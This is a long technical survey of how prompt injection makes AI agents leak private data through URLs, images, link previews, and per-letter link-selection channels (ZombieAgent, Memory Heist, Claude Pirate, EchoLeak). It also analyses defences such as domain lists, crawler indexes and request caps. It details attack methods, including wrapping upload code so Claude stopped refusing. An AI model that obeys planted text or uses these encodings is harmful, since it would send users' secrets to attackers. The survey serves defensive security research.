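Withholding tool descriptions from the model at first may help more. Newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code initially show it only the names of installed tools. Xie and colleagues tested old and new versions, all running Claude Sonnet 4, with a malicious tool designed to make the agent run a harmful command. The attack succeeded ten times out of ten in the old version of Cursor and once in ten in the new one. In Claude Code the rate fell from six in ten to zero. The experiment measured harmful commands, not data leaked through arguments, but a description the model never sees can't make it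 leak its context either. But an agent with a real reason to use the tool will still have to read its parameters.

### Which coding agents ask before they fetch

An approval prompt gives the user a chance to notice a suspicious URL before the request goes out. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined whether eight widely used coding agents show such a prompt. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model and analyzed the agents' code. They withheld the products' names because the vendors were still handling the researchers' reports.

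Four of the agents had a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and only one used it without asking the user for approval. That agent also read files anywhere on the computer without approval, so a planted instruction could make it read a private key and send the key out in a URL. Its context already included the contents of any files the user had open. The researchers reported the missing approval prompt to the vendor, but their paper doesn't mention a fix.

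Another agent always asked before using its own fetch tool, but it also accepted tools from extensions to the VS Code editor and let each extension's author decide whether to ask. Lee and colleagues checked the ten most-installed extensions that offered tools. Seven ran without approval, including a web search extension that Microsoft published. A user who saw the agent ask before each fetch could reasonably but wrongly believe that it sent nothing to the web without permission.

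Several vendors classed some of the reported problems as intended behavior, because the user starts the task that leads to them. The products have probably changed since the 2025 tests, but the paper is still evidence that agents with nearly identical features handled the same read differently.

### Images in the agent's answer

An agent can also send data out without calling a tool, by putting an image's URL in its answer. The program that displays the answer loads the image from that URL, and the server receives the whole URL, including any private data the model put there. The user may see only a broken image, or nothing if the image is a single transparent pixel.

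Lee and colleagues found this weakness in an agent that turned text into diagrams. The attack used a GitHub issue with planted instructions to read an API key from a file and draw a diagram containing an image whose URL included the key. The agent needed no approval to read the file, and the image loaded as soon as the diagram appeared. The vendor has fixed the flaw, which other researchers had also reported.

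Vendors often respond to such leaks by letting their pages load images only from a list of approved sites. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* compares cases in which attackers got past this defense. One is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. A planted instruction made Copilot write an image address in an unusual format that its link filter didn't recognize. Because the page's list of approved sites would still have blocked an image from the attacker's server, the researchers pointed the image at a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list and fetched any address it was given. The victim's browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's server, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

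A year later, the security company Varonis found a related chain of flaws in the enterprise version of Copilot and named it SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). The attack began with a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which made it hard for link filters to spot, as The Next Web pointed out. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran a request hidden in it as though the victim had typed it. The request was to search for something private, such as the contents of an email, and put the result into an image's address.

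Copilot displayed its answer as it wrote it, and the browser loaded the image before Microsoft's software had cleaned the text. The image's address pointed to Bing's image search, an approved site, which then fetched the attacker's URL. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* lists the mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint among the places an attacker could have searched. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

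In Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307), which Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot, the assistant made the requests itself, as in ShadowLeak, without using an image. Microsoft's safeguard against leaks covered only Copilot's first request, so the attacker instructed Copilot to make each request twice. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions and extract a little more data with each exchange. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

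The image may also load later, in a different program. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's Microsoft files. The agent could send messages to its own user without approval, and those messages could contain images from outside sites that loaded when the user opened the message. According to Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, an attacker could use these images to obtain links that download the user's files without a login. PromptArmor reported a high success rate, including against Claude Opus 4.7. When PromptArmor published in May 2026, it described the product as vulnerable, and Willison mentioned no fix in a note that month.

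Willison also recorded a January 2026 flaw in the email assistant Superhuman, in which planted text in one email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker. The application allowed images from docs.google.com, where the attacker had set up a Google Form. Google Forms saves data that arrives in a GET request, the method that HTTP defines as a read, so every attempt to load the "image" saved data to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

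### Link previews in messaging apps

People increasingly talk to agents through messaging apps, where link previews bring a page's text into the chat and also send data out. The request for each preview includes the full URL, which the page's owner can read. If planted text makes an agent write a link containing private data, the app sends that data to the page's owner as soon as the agent replies. Without previews, the data would be sent only if the user clicked the link.

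Rehberger demonstrated the problem in Slack in 2024, in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Slack previews links by default, including links that other programs post. Slack's servers send the request for the preview, so the user's company would not see it on its network, as in ShadowLeak. Developers can turn previews off with two settings in each message they post. Willison wrote about the finding in August 2024 and noted that Discord also previews links.

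Despite that warning, Anthropic's tool server for Slack had the same leak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), a July 2025 entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Anthropic had already deprecated the server, so anyone still running it should replace it.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported in 2026 that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, was vulnerable by default to data theft through link previews when people used it in Telegram. PromptArmor set up a public website where anyone could test an agent by asking it to write a link and then checking whether a preview request arrived. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists agents in Slack and Discord, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio in Teams, as affected. OpenClaw's users can turn off Telegram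 previews with one line in its settings file, but the link still appears in the chat, and clicking it sends the data.

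## How a choice among fixed addresses leaks data

In ShadowLeak, the agent wrote an employee's details into the URL it opened. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from adding anything to a URL, and Anthropic lets its web fetch tool open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. These rules keep private text out of the request, but the agent still chooses which permitted addresses to open, and whoever runs the site can see those choices in the server's log.

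An attacker could put two links on a page, with text telling the agent to open the first if the user's inbox mentions a divorce lawyer and the second if it doesn't. The attacker writes both addresses in advance, so neither contains anything private, but a request for the first reveals to the attacker that the inbox mentions a divorce lawyer. This is a selection channel, in which the agent's choice among several fixed requests encodes the secret.

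### How much a choice can carry

A choice between two links can reveal one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among four can reveal two bits, and a choice among n can reveal log₂(n). A series of k requests is one of nᵏ possible sequences, so it reveals at most k × log₂(n) bits. It reveals that much only if the attacker thought all the sequences equally likely beforehand. For example, an attacker who already suspects that the user's name is Anna learns very little from a request that stands for "a".

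With 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, each choice carries up to 4.75 bits. A ten-character name takes ten requests. Encryption keys are often 128 bits long, and sending one takes 27 requests (128 / 4.75 ≈ 26.9) if the agent first converts it to base 27. Software often displays such a key as 32 characters, and an agent that sent those one by one would need 32 requests.

The amount of data leaked grows in proportion to the number of requests, but doubling the number of links adds only one bit per request. A longer list can still help an attacker. For example, with 1,296 links, each link can stand for a pair of letters or digits, which halves the number of requests needed compared with one link per character.

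### ZombieAgent

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, one of the researchers who found ShadowLeak, got around OpenAI's ban on ChatGPT changing URLs. This attack also starts with an email. The email lists complete URLs on the attacker's site, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. When the user next asks ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it reads the email and follows the instructions there. It finds the private information, converts it to lowercase and opens the matching URL for each character in turn, which doesn't break the rule because the URLs are unchanged.

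The attacker has to know the order of the characters, and requests don't always arrive in the order the agent made them. Babo solved this by giving each character a separate URL for each position, so one URL means "a in first place" and another "a in second place". A block of b characters needs 26 × b URLs for letters and 10 × b for digits, or 360 in total for a block of ten.

Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. On 29 September he sent an improved version that he said worked every time, and Bugcrowd reproduced it the next day. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026.

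Babo also made the leak continue from one conversation to the next. OpenAI didn't let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the service afterward. A file that the user shared with ChatGPT could therefore plant two rules in its memory. Under the first, whenever the user wrote anything, ChatGPT would look up a particular email from the attacker and follow it. Under the second, it would remember any sensitive information the user mentioned. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes the result as a persistent spy tool. Even a leak of a few dozen characters per conversation can add up to a lot of data over a month.

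Other researchers had used the same idea, which Rehberger first described in 2023. In November 2025, the security company Tenable published *HackedGPT*, which reported seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk*, the researchers used one method to send data out one character at a time through Bing's tracking links, which forward the visitor to another address.

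In January 2026, OpenAI explained that its agents automatically fetch only URLs that an independent crawler has already seen on the public web. This makes a selection attack harder to set up, because the attacker's links must be in the index first. But Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that anybody with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already. An attacker could assign a letter or digit to each page, even if the pages are ordinary articles written years ago, and explain the code in the planted text. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of attack in its paper on the rule.

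### The Memory Heist

On 9 July 2026, Ayush Paul published the Memory Heist, which targeted the memory that Claude keeps of past conversations. At the time, Claude's fetch tool could open addresses that the user had typed, addresses that Claude's search tool had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic had documented the last of these, as Willison (2025) had noticed the previous September.

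Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop. People who visited it in a browser saw the shop, but the server used cloaking to send Claude a fake Cloudflare security check. According to Willison (2026), this page asked AI assistants to identify their user by looking the person up in a directory, one letter at a time. Each directory page had 27 links. The link for "a" led to a page with 27 more, whose addresses added a second letter after the "a". Claude spelled out Paul's name this way, then his employer and home city.

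dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about the attack, estimates that the three answers took about 30 requests and carried up to 143 bits. Claude made all of them in a single turn. Paul had never told Claude where he grew up. It worked out the city from the name of a hackathon he had attended in high school, so a user can't tell what might leak by trying to remember what they have told the assistant.

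In the Memory Heist, the attacker's server could write each new page after Claude had chosen a link on the previous one. The attacker therefore had to supply only 27 links at a time, although there are about 206 trillion possible addresses for names of ten characters. Each address contained all the letters chosen so far, so Claude never opened the same address twice, and the longest address gave the whole name whatever order the requests arrived in.

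Anthropic confirmed the flaw but paid Paul no bounty, saying that it had already found the flaw internally. It fixed the flaw by stopping the fetch tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* describes a reconstruction of the attack on a test agent. Each page had 37 links, one for each letter and digit and one for a hyphen. The researchers recovered an entire API key from the server's log, with one to two seconds between requests. They had told the agent to follow instructions it found on web pages, so the test shows what the channel can carry once an agent complies, but not how often a commercial agent would comply.

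### Caching, bans on repeat visits and caps

Rehberger proposes two ways to make the attack harder. The software could store each response for a few minutes and reuse it, or it could refuse to open the same URL twice in one session. In both cases the server receives only the first request for each link, which defeats the simplest version of the attack. If an agent spelled "banana" with one link per letter, the attacker's server would receive requests only for b, a and n. Rehberger expects some leakage to remain.

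The table shows how much an attacker can learn from ten requests when there is one link for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and how each remedy changes that amount.

| What the agent may do | What the attacker can tell apart | Maximum leak |
|---|---|---|
| Open any of 36 links, as often as it likes | 36¹⁰ sequences | 51.7 bits |
| Open each of 36 links at most once | 36 × 35 × … × 27 sequences | 49.7 bits |
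| Open each of 36 links at most once, with the order hidden from the attacker | Sets of ten links out of 36 | 27.9 bits |
| Open each of 360 position-numbered links at most once, with the order hidden | 36¹⁰ strings of ten characters | 51.7 bits |
| Open any of 36 links, but make only five requests | 36⁵ sequences | 25.8 bits |

Forbidding repeat visits reduces the leak by only two bits, because the agent still has 27 links to choose from at its tenth request. Hiding the order reduces it by another 21.8 bits, because ten links can arrive in about 3.6 million orders and the attacker can no longer tell them apart. But a defender can't rely on the order being hidden. An agent that waits for each page before requesting the next sends its requests in sequence, a second or more apart, as Tencent's agent did.

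Position-numbered links restore the full 51.7 bits even if the software forbids repeats and scrambles the order. An agent that managed a more complicated encoding could send about 63 bits by choosing any ten of those 360 links, regardless of order. Neither remedy would have affected the Memory Heist.

A ban on repeats also does not usefully limit the leak by itself. An agent that opened all 36 links once each, in an order that encodes the secret, could in theory send 138 bits, enough for a 128-bit key. The attacker can raise that figure by adding links.

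A cap on the number of requests works better because the defender controls it. Cutting ten requests to five halves the leak, however the attacker encodes the data. The attacker can respond only by offering more links per choice, and the number needed grows quickly. Sending a 128-bit key in ten requests would take about 7,100 links for each choice. At 40 characters per link, that list would fill around 70,000 tokens of the agent's context.

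Anthropic offers developers such a cap, a setting called "max_uses", but its documentation in mid-2026 gave no default limit. According to a newer version, the cap applies to a single turn and failed fetches count toward it. Counting failures is the right choice, since a failed fetch can still leak data. Applying the cap to a single turn is a weakness, because an agent with a cap of five could make 50 fetches over ten turns, enough to leak two 128-bit keys even with only 36 links to choose from. A cap on the whole session would be tighter, and persistent attacks such as Babo's would call for one that covers several sessions.

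Caps also interfere with useful work. An agent researching a report may open dozens of pages, while an attacker with 36 links needs only 25 requests to steal a 128-bit key. A separate cap for each website would leave more room for research, but an attacker can spread the links over several domains.

Caching can eliminate the leak only if the copies are stored before the agent asks for them. An ordinary cache has to request a page the first time, and the attacker sees that request. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode relies on copies stored in advance, so the site's operator can't see which page the agent chose. OpenAI says that in this mode search results may be out of date or missing, and Deep Research and agent mode are turned off. It also warns that connected apps, which receive requests of their own, may still pose a risk.

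### Lampson's confinement problem

This problem is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing any of the data to the program's owner. The customer can see poor results if the program does its job badly, but there is usually no sign if it leaks the data.

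Lampson found that a program could leak data through storage, for instance by writing a file that the program's owner reads later. It could also use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, by encoding data in the amount charged. A third route was what he named covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". His example was a program that varies the computer's speed in a pattern that another program can detect.

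dyb calls the Memory Heist a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Lampson's bill is arguably a closer match. A web request is meant to tell a site which page the visitor wants, just as a bill is meant to tell the owner what the customer owes, and in both cases the secret travels in a message that has a proper purpose. Lampson thought that strict rules on the form of the bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that removing it entirely would take much more. Rules that restrict an agent to fixed addresses have had the same effect on web requests.

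Lampson proposed a way to remove the leak, which he called masking. The customer decides in advance everything the program puts into the channel, so nothing in it can depend on the private data. Before an agent reads anything private, the user would have to list the pages it will open. That is practical for some tasks, such as summarizing five known websites, but people often want an agent to choose pages based on what it knows about them. An agent helping someone with a rare illness will open pages about that illness, and the sites' logs will record those visits even if nobody has attacked the agent. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the channel, as a cap on requests does.

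Even an agent with no choice of address can send a little data. If it may open a single fixed page up to ten times, the number of visits has eleven possible values, from zero to ten, and carries up to 3.5 bits. If it must open ten given pages once each, the order can carry 21.8 bits. Data can also leak through a timing channel, which Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, define as one that transmits information "by when something happens (rather than what)". An agent that makes either a short or a long pause between requests sends one bit per pause, or nine bits over ten requests.

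Network delays would blur such a signal, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can carry data reliably over a noisy channel, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the sender has some effect on what the receiver observes. dyb adds the choice of tool and the wording of the agent's visible answer to the list. The two disclosed attacks needed none of these, since choosing among links was easier and carried more data.

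### Which secrets are short enough

A few bits per request are enough to leak many of the things people most want to keep private. The table lists the fewest requests that could carry each secret with 27 links, assuming an efficient code.

| Secret | Size | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact, such as whether a company plans a merger | 1 bit | 1 |
| A four-digit PIN, or one city out of 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 3 |
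| A six-digit login code | 19.9 bits | 5 |
| A ten-digit phone number | 33.2 bits | 7 |
| A 128-bit key | 128 bits | 27 |
| A 256-bit key | 256 bits | 54 |
| An email of 1,800 letters, spelled out | About 8,600 bits | 1,800 |

At the speed of Tencent's test agent, the login code would take five to ten seconds to leak, well within the few minutes that such codes usually stay valid. The 128-bit key would take under a minute. The email would take between half an hour and an hour, and a user or a monitoring system would have a good chance of noticing the 1,800 requests.

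A cap of ten requests would protect the keys and the email in a single session. With 27 links, ten requests reveal at most 47.5 bits of a 128-bit key, and the attacker couldn't guess the rest. The cap would not protect the PIN, the login code or the phone number.

Long documents are less safe than the table suggests, because the agent can read them and send only what the attacker wants to know. For example, the minutes of a board meeting may run to forty pages, but whether the board approved a sale is one bit, which the agent can send by choosing which of two links to open.

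## Rules on which addresses an agent may fetch

An agent that writes its own URLs can leak a whole paragraph in one request, while an agent that can only choose among ready-made links leaks a few bits per request. Several vendors therefore limit the URLs their agents may open. An address rule allows or blocks a URL based on its host or where the URL came from. Ordinary software applies the rule after the model has written a call and before any request goes out. Planted text may lead the model to try a forbidden URL, but the software will still block the request.

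Vendors use four main rules. The table shows how each rule handles a URL to which the agent has added private data, as in ShadowLeak, and a set of ready-made links that each stand for a letter, as in ZombieAgent.

| The agent may open | A URL with private data added | Ready-made links, one per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Any page on an approved domain | Leaks if the attacker can observe requests to an approved domain | Leaks on the same condition |
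| URLs that an independent crawler has already seen | The software refuses or warns the user | Leaks if the crawler has seen the links |
| URLs that the user or a search supplied | The software refuses | Leaks if a search returns the links |
| Stored copies of pages | No request reaches the site | No request reaches the site |

### Lists of approved domains

A domain list names the sites an agent may contact, and the software refuses any URL whose host is not on it. Developers set this list in Anthropic's fetch tool with the "allowed_domains" option. Each entry also covers the domain's subdomains, and developers can limit an entry to one part of a site, such as example.com/blog.

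If an attacker can learn nothing from any site on the list of allowed domains, the agent's fetches can't leak data to that attacker, whatever URLs the model writes. Willison (2025) considered the domain list a much stronger mechanism than the fetch tool's other protections, but he called finding domains that nobody could use to steal data "a tricky proposition".

The software has to match host names correctly. Claude Code opened pages on a few trusted sites without asking the user. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), versions before 1.0.111 accepted any host whose name began with a trusted name. The owner of example.com could create the host modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com and receive requests that the user had never approved. The software should have compared names from the end, because the end of a host name determines who controls it. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

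The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", so two different domains can both appear to be amazon.com. An administrator who pasted the wrong one into a list of approved domains would approve a stranger's site. Anthropic advises developers to use only plain Latin characters in their domain lists and to check the lists regularly.

Even a correct list of approved domains can fail because of redirects, in which a server answers a request by sending the visitor to another address. Many reputable sites redirect visitors, and OpenAI warns that checking only the first domain lets an attacker route a request through a trusted site to their own. Software can prevent this by checking every address in the chain. That doesn't help if the trusted site contacts the attacker's server itself, as Microsoft's Teams and Bing services did in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, because software on the user's side can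 then check only the request to the approved host.

A domain list suits an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions from a company's own documentation. It works poorly for a research assistant, because useful pages are spread across more sites than anyone can list. OpenAI points out that a strict list causes frequent warnings, which can train people to dismiss them without thinking.

### Approved sites where the attacker has an account

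An attacker who can open an account on an approved site doesn't need to control the site. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger demonstrated this in October 2025. Anthropic had recently given network access to Claude's code interpreter, the isolated environment where Claude runs programs. By default, the interpreter could reach only a short list of domains, which Anthropic presented as a way to install software packages. The first entry was api.anthropic.com, the address through which other programs use Claude.

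That address also accepts file uploads. Each upload includes an API key, and the file goes into the account that the key belongs to. Rehberger planted text in a document and asked Claude to summarize the document. Claude then saved the user's most recent conversation to a file and ran a short program that uploaded the file to Rehberger's account with his key.

Claude often refused when it saw a key in the planted text, until Rehberger surrounded the upload code with harmless code. Each upload could hold 30 megabytes (about 240 million bits), compared with about 143 bits in the whole Memory Heist.

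Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Five days later, it said such reports were in scope and it had closed this one by mistake. According to dyb, Anthropic has since restricted access to the upload service. In January 2026, PromptArmor used the same method to steal files through Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. Cowork's default list also included Anthropic's own domain, as Willison (2026) noted. dyb lists tighter permissions as Anthropic's response.

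A domain list that allows reads from a host also allows uploads to it, even though an upload is a write. Only the key inside the request distinguished the attacker's account from the user's, and the list filtered requests by host, not by key. Rehberger suggested that the code interpreter let Claude connect only to the logged-in user's account.

Blocking uploads would have stopped both of these attacks, but an attacker with an account can also get information from plain reads. *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a case involving Hugging Face, where people publish AI models. From version 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed the flaw in 2.1.163, all of huggingface.co was approved in advance for Claude Code's fetch tool, so the agent could open any page there without asking, even if the user had restricted which tools it could use.

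Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, so an attacker who publishes a model there can learn from its download count that somebody fetched one of those files, even without access to the site's server logs. The attacker could use planted text to tell the agent how to choose among several such models, and the counts would reveal its choices.

For example, an attacker could publish 128 models, one for each bit of a 128-bit key. The agent would leak the key by fetching a file from only the models whose bit is 1, which takes 64 fetches on average. The order of the fetches doesn't matter, and the agent never opens the same address twice, so neither scrambling the order nor forbidding repeat visits would stop the leak.

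The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 6.0 out of 10, with a high effect on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. It lists covert storage channel, the modern name for Lampson's leak through storage, among the flaw's categories. dyb says Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing the domain from the approved list.

A narrower entry, such as one covering only the site's documentation pages, would have kept the agent away from strangers' models. The fetch tool can enforce it because the tool handles the full URL. A company firewall can usually read only the host name unless the company decrypts the traffic.

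### URLs that a crawler has already seen

In January 2026, OpenAI described a rule that checks the whole URL in a short explanation and a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Before an agent opens a URL automatically, the software looks for that exact URL in an index of public pages. OpenAI's crawler builds the index by exploring the web, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the URL is in the index, the agent opens it. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

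Suppose planted text tells an agent to add its user's email address to the end of a URL. The crawler has almost certainly never seen that URL, because no public page links to it, so the software stops the request without needing to recognize the email address or judge whether the site is trustworthy. Encoding the email address in Base64, as in ShadowLeak, makes no difference, because the URL containing the encoded address isn't in the index either.

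OpenAI's stated guarantee is limited to "preventing the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". It covers only quiet leaks, because a user who sees the warning can still open the link and send the data.

The paper acknowledges that ready-made links still work, and Embrace The Red adds that an attacker could use thousands of them. As OpenAI describes the rule, the software checks whether a URL is in the index, and the agent need not have seen the URL before. Planted text could therefore describe a pattern for the URLs instead of listing them all.

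An attacker might publish 10,000 pages whose addresses end in the numbers 0000 to 9999. If the crawler had recorded them all, a single request could reveal a four-digit PIN, and ten could reveal a 128-bit key. The attacker would not need to fill the agent's context with a long list of links. OpenAI could make this harder by keeping large sets of near-identical pages out of the index, but a patient attacker could use ordinary articles instead.

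Links in the user's own messages are also an exception. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats a URL the user enters as safe for the rest of the chat. That makes sense for a link the user chose, but someone who pastes a long email into the chat may also be pasting a stranger's links without having read them.

The rule causes the most trouble with pages that a crawler can't have visited. These include news published a few minutes ago and links made for one person, such as a delivery-tracking page or a document shared by link. The software can't distinguish these links from ones in which the agent has hidden data, so either the user has to decide whether to trust the link or the agent has to find the information elsewhere.

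OpenAI reached this rule after several years of weaker ones. Rehberger reported in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through URLs, and OpenAI introduced its first check that December without explaining how it decided which URLs were safe. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how a malicious web page or PDF could bypass that check and make ChatGPT send out details of the user's past chats, which were already in its context. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, which stopped this attack.

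### URLs that the user or a search supplied

Anthropic's fetch tool opens a URL only if it has already appeared in the conversation, in a place where Claude couldn't have made it up. URLs in the user's messages and in search results qualify, but a URL that appears only in Claude's own writing doesn't. This prevents Claude from attaching private data to an address and then opening it. When Willison tested this in the Claude app in September 2025, the tool refused URLs that Claude had constructed.

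The rule needs no index, so it also works for a page published a minute ago, as long as the user supplies the link. But it is safe only if outsiders cannot add URLs to the places the software trusts. Willison pointed out that many applications paste emails or documents into what the model receives as the user's message. Any link in that material then counts as one the user supplied. The software also accepts URLs in the results of the developer's own tools, so a mail tool can bring in links from an attacker's email.

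In July 2026, after the Memory Heist, Anthropic stopped the Claude app from following links on pages it had fetched. According to Willison, the remaining rule allows only exact URLs that the user has entered or the search tool has returned.

Developers who build their own agents with Claude don't get the stricter rule by default. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the fetch tool's documentation, still listed links from fetched pages as a permitted source in November 2026. Developers can exclude these links with the "url_sources" setting, which separately controls whether the tool accepts URLs from user messages, the developer's own tools, and Anthropic's search and fetch tools. Developers should exclude them for any agent that handles private data and doesn't need to follow links.

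The documentation also describes a subtler gap. If a developer gives Claude a tool that runs code and returns its output, Claude can write a program that prints a URL containing private data. The URL then appears in a tool result, so by default the software accepts it even though Claude wrote it. The same happens when an error message quotes a URL from Claude's input.

The developer can exclude the code-running tool by name or accept URLs only from tools on a list. The list is safer because a new tool won't count as a source until somebody adds it, whereas a developer who excludes tools by name has to remember to check each new one.

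Anthropic has also added a check on the URL's contents. The tool refuses a URL that seems to contain a password or API key unless the same credential appears in the user's message or the application's standing instructions. Finding the credential in a file or an email isn't enough. The check protects some of the most valuable secrets even if the URL came from a permitted source, but it doesn't cover names or medical details.

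Anthropic's rule makes an agent worse at browsing. After the July change, the Claude app can't follow a link from one page of a manual to the next unless the user supplies that link or a search finds it. dyb suggests letting Claude follow links only on sites that the user has named in that conversation, which would require one extra confirmation. This would stop an unfamiliar site from leading Claude through a series of links, but it would fail if the user had been tricked into naming the attacker's site.

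An attacker could also use search results, by publishing a page for each letter and planting text that tells Claude to search for them. The attack would work only if the search tool returned enough of those pages, which is harder to arrange than putting 27 links on a page. A cap on the number of fetches would limit how much data gets out. Developers can't set one in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, where the fetch tool is on by default.

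### Stored copies only

The strictest of the four rules is to let the agent read only copies of pages that the provider has already stored, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does. Anthropic's fetch tool also returns stored copies by default, but only to save time, and it requests the page from the site when it has no copy.

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June, as Willison (2026) reported with approval. By December, OpenAI was describing it as a setting for people and organizations that handle sensitive data, rather than for everyone. The mode disables live browsing, Deep Research and agent mode, and ordinary answers may not show images. ChatGPT also can't download files to analyze them, and code it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't use the network. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which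 is more convenient but leaves that chat without its protection.

Lockdown Mode doesn't turn off memory or file uploads, so the agent may still hold private data and read planted text. It also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so turning it on in ChatGPT doesn't protect confidential files that a developer gives to Codex.

Connected apps are another limit, because a request to an app may leave OpenAI's network. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services when that access conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable any action, read or write, in an app they don't trust. It rates reads through a trusted app as medium risk, since they are less likely to carry data out but can still supply private data for an attacker to steal.

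### Paths the rule doesn't cover

An address rule protects only the requests that are checked against it. Rovo is an AI agent for Atlassian's workplace products, including the task tracker Jira and Confluence, which stores a company's documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that turning off web search in Rovo left another way to reach the web.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploaded a guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organize Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to a URL on the attacker's site and opened that URL. The attacker could then read the tickets and documents in the site's log. Rovo did not ask for approval, and a user who returned to the chat later saw only suggested changes to the tickets.

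Rovo sent the data through its URL retrieval tool, which opens web pages. An administrator who turned off web search for the whole organization would reasonably have expected Rovo to stop contacting outside sites, but the retrieval tool stayed on. The tool also did not check URLs that the agent had written itself, so either OpenAI's or Anthropic's rule would have stopped the request if Atlassian had applied it there.

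Rovo could also leak data through the web images it displayed in its answers, so fixing the retrieval tool alone would not have closed every route for data theft. PromptArmor reported the problems to Atlassian on 23 May and published them more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

OpenAI's own products have had similar gaps. After the company added its first URL check to ChatGPT, Rehberger found that the macOS and iOS apps didn't use it. He expects such gaps to recur because a developer building a new feature may not know the check exists.

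PromptArmor's *OpenAI API logs unpatched data exfiltration* describes a leak in the website where developers review their applications' activity. An application might protect its users by refusing to display images in its model's answers, but those answers also appear in OpenAI's logs. When a developer opened one there, the log viewer loaded the image, and the request carried the data to the attacker. The application's protection did not prevent this because the log viewer made the request. Link previews in messaging apps cause the same problem, since the app makes the request after the agent has finished.

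An address rule built into an agent's fetch tool has no effect on other tools, such as curl, a standard program for downloading from the web. In a 2026 demonstration by Rehberger, a user asked Claude Code to summarize a web page. According to TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the agent first tried its fetch tool, then used curl and followed a redirect. Claude Code was running in auto mode, so it switched tools without asking for permission. A developer can apply the rule to every program on the agent's machine by making them all connect through a single gateway. The gateway would still miss requests from other machines, such as when Slack's servers fetch a link preview.

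### Planted text on permitted pages

None of these rules stops an agent from reading planted text on a page it may open. A domain list can include sites where strangers write, as Claude's did with GitHub. OpenAI's index shows that a URL is public, but the page may contain a hostile comment, or its owner may have changed it since the crawler's visit. OpenAI states that its rule doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A search can also return an attacker's page, and a user can paste in a link without knowing what it leads to.

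Stored copies can also contain planted text, but unlike in the Memory Heist, the attacker can't write each new page in response to the agent's last choice. The text can still distort the agent's answer or direct the agent to a tool that the address rule doesn't cover, such as a lookup that sends its arguments to an unknown third party.

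## Inspecting outgoing requests for leaked data

Unlike an address rule, which mostly ignores what a request contains, a filter can read the arguments of a tool call after the model writes it and block the call if they seem to include private data. Companies have long filtered employees' email and web traffic this way, under the name data loss prevention, and Anthropic's check for passwords and API keys in URLs applies the same idea to an agent. A filter is most attractive when an agent needs the whole web and a domain list is impractical.

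### What a filter looks for

A keyword filter searches a request for strings such as "password" or "api_key", or for digits in the pattern of a credit card number. It takes little compute, but it misses secrets that match neither, such as a random 40-character key in a field called "data".

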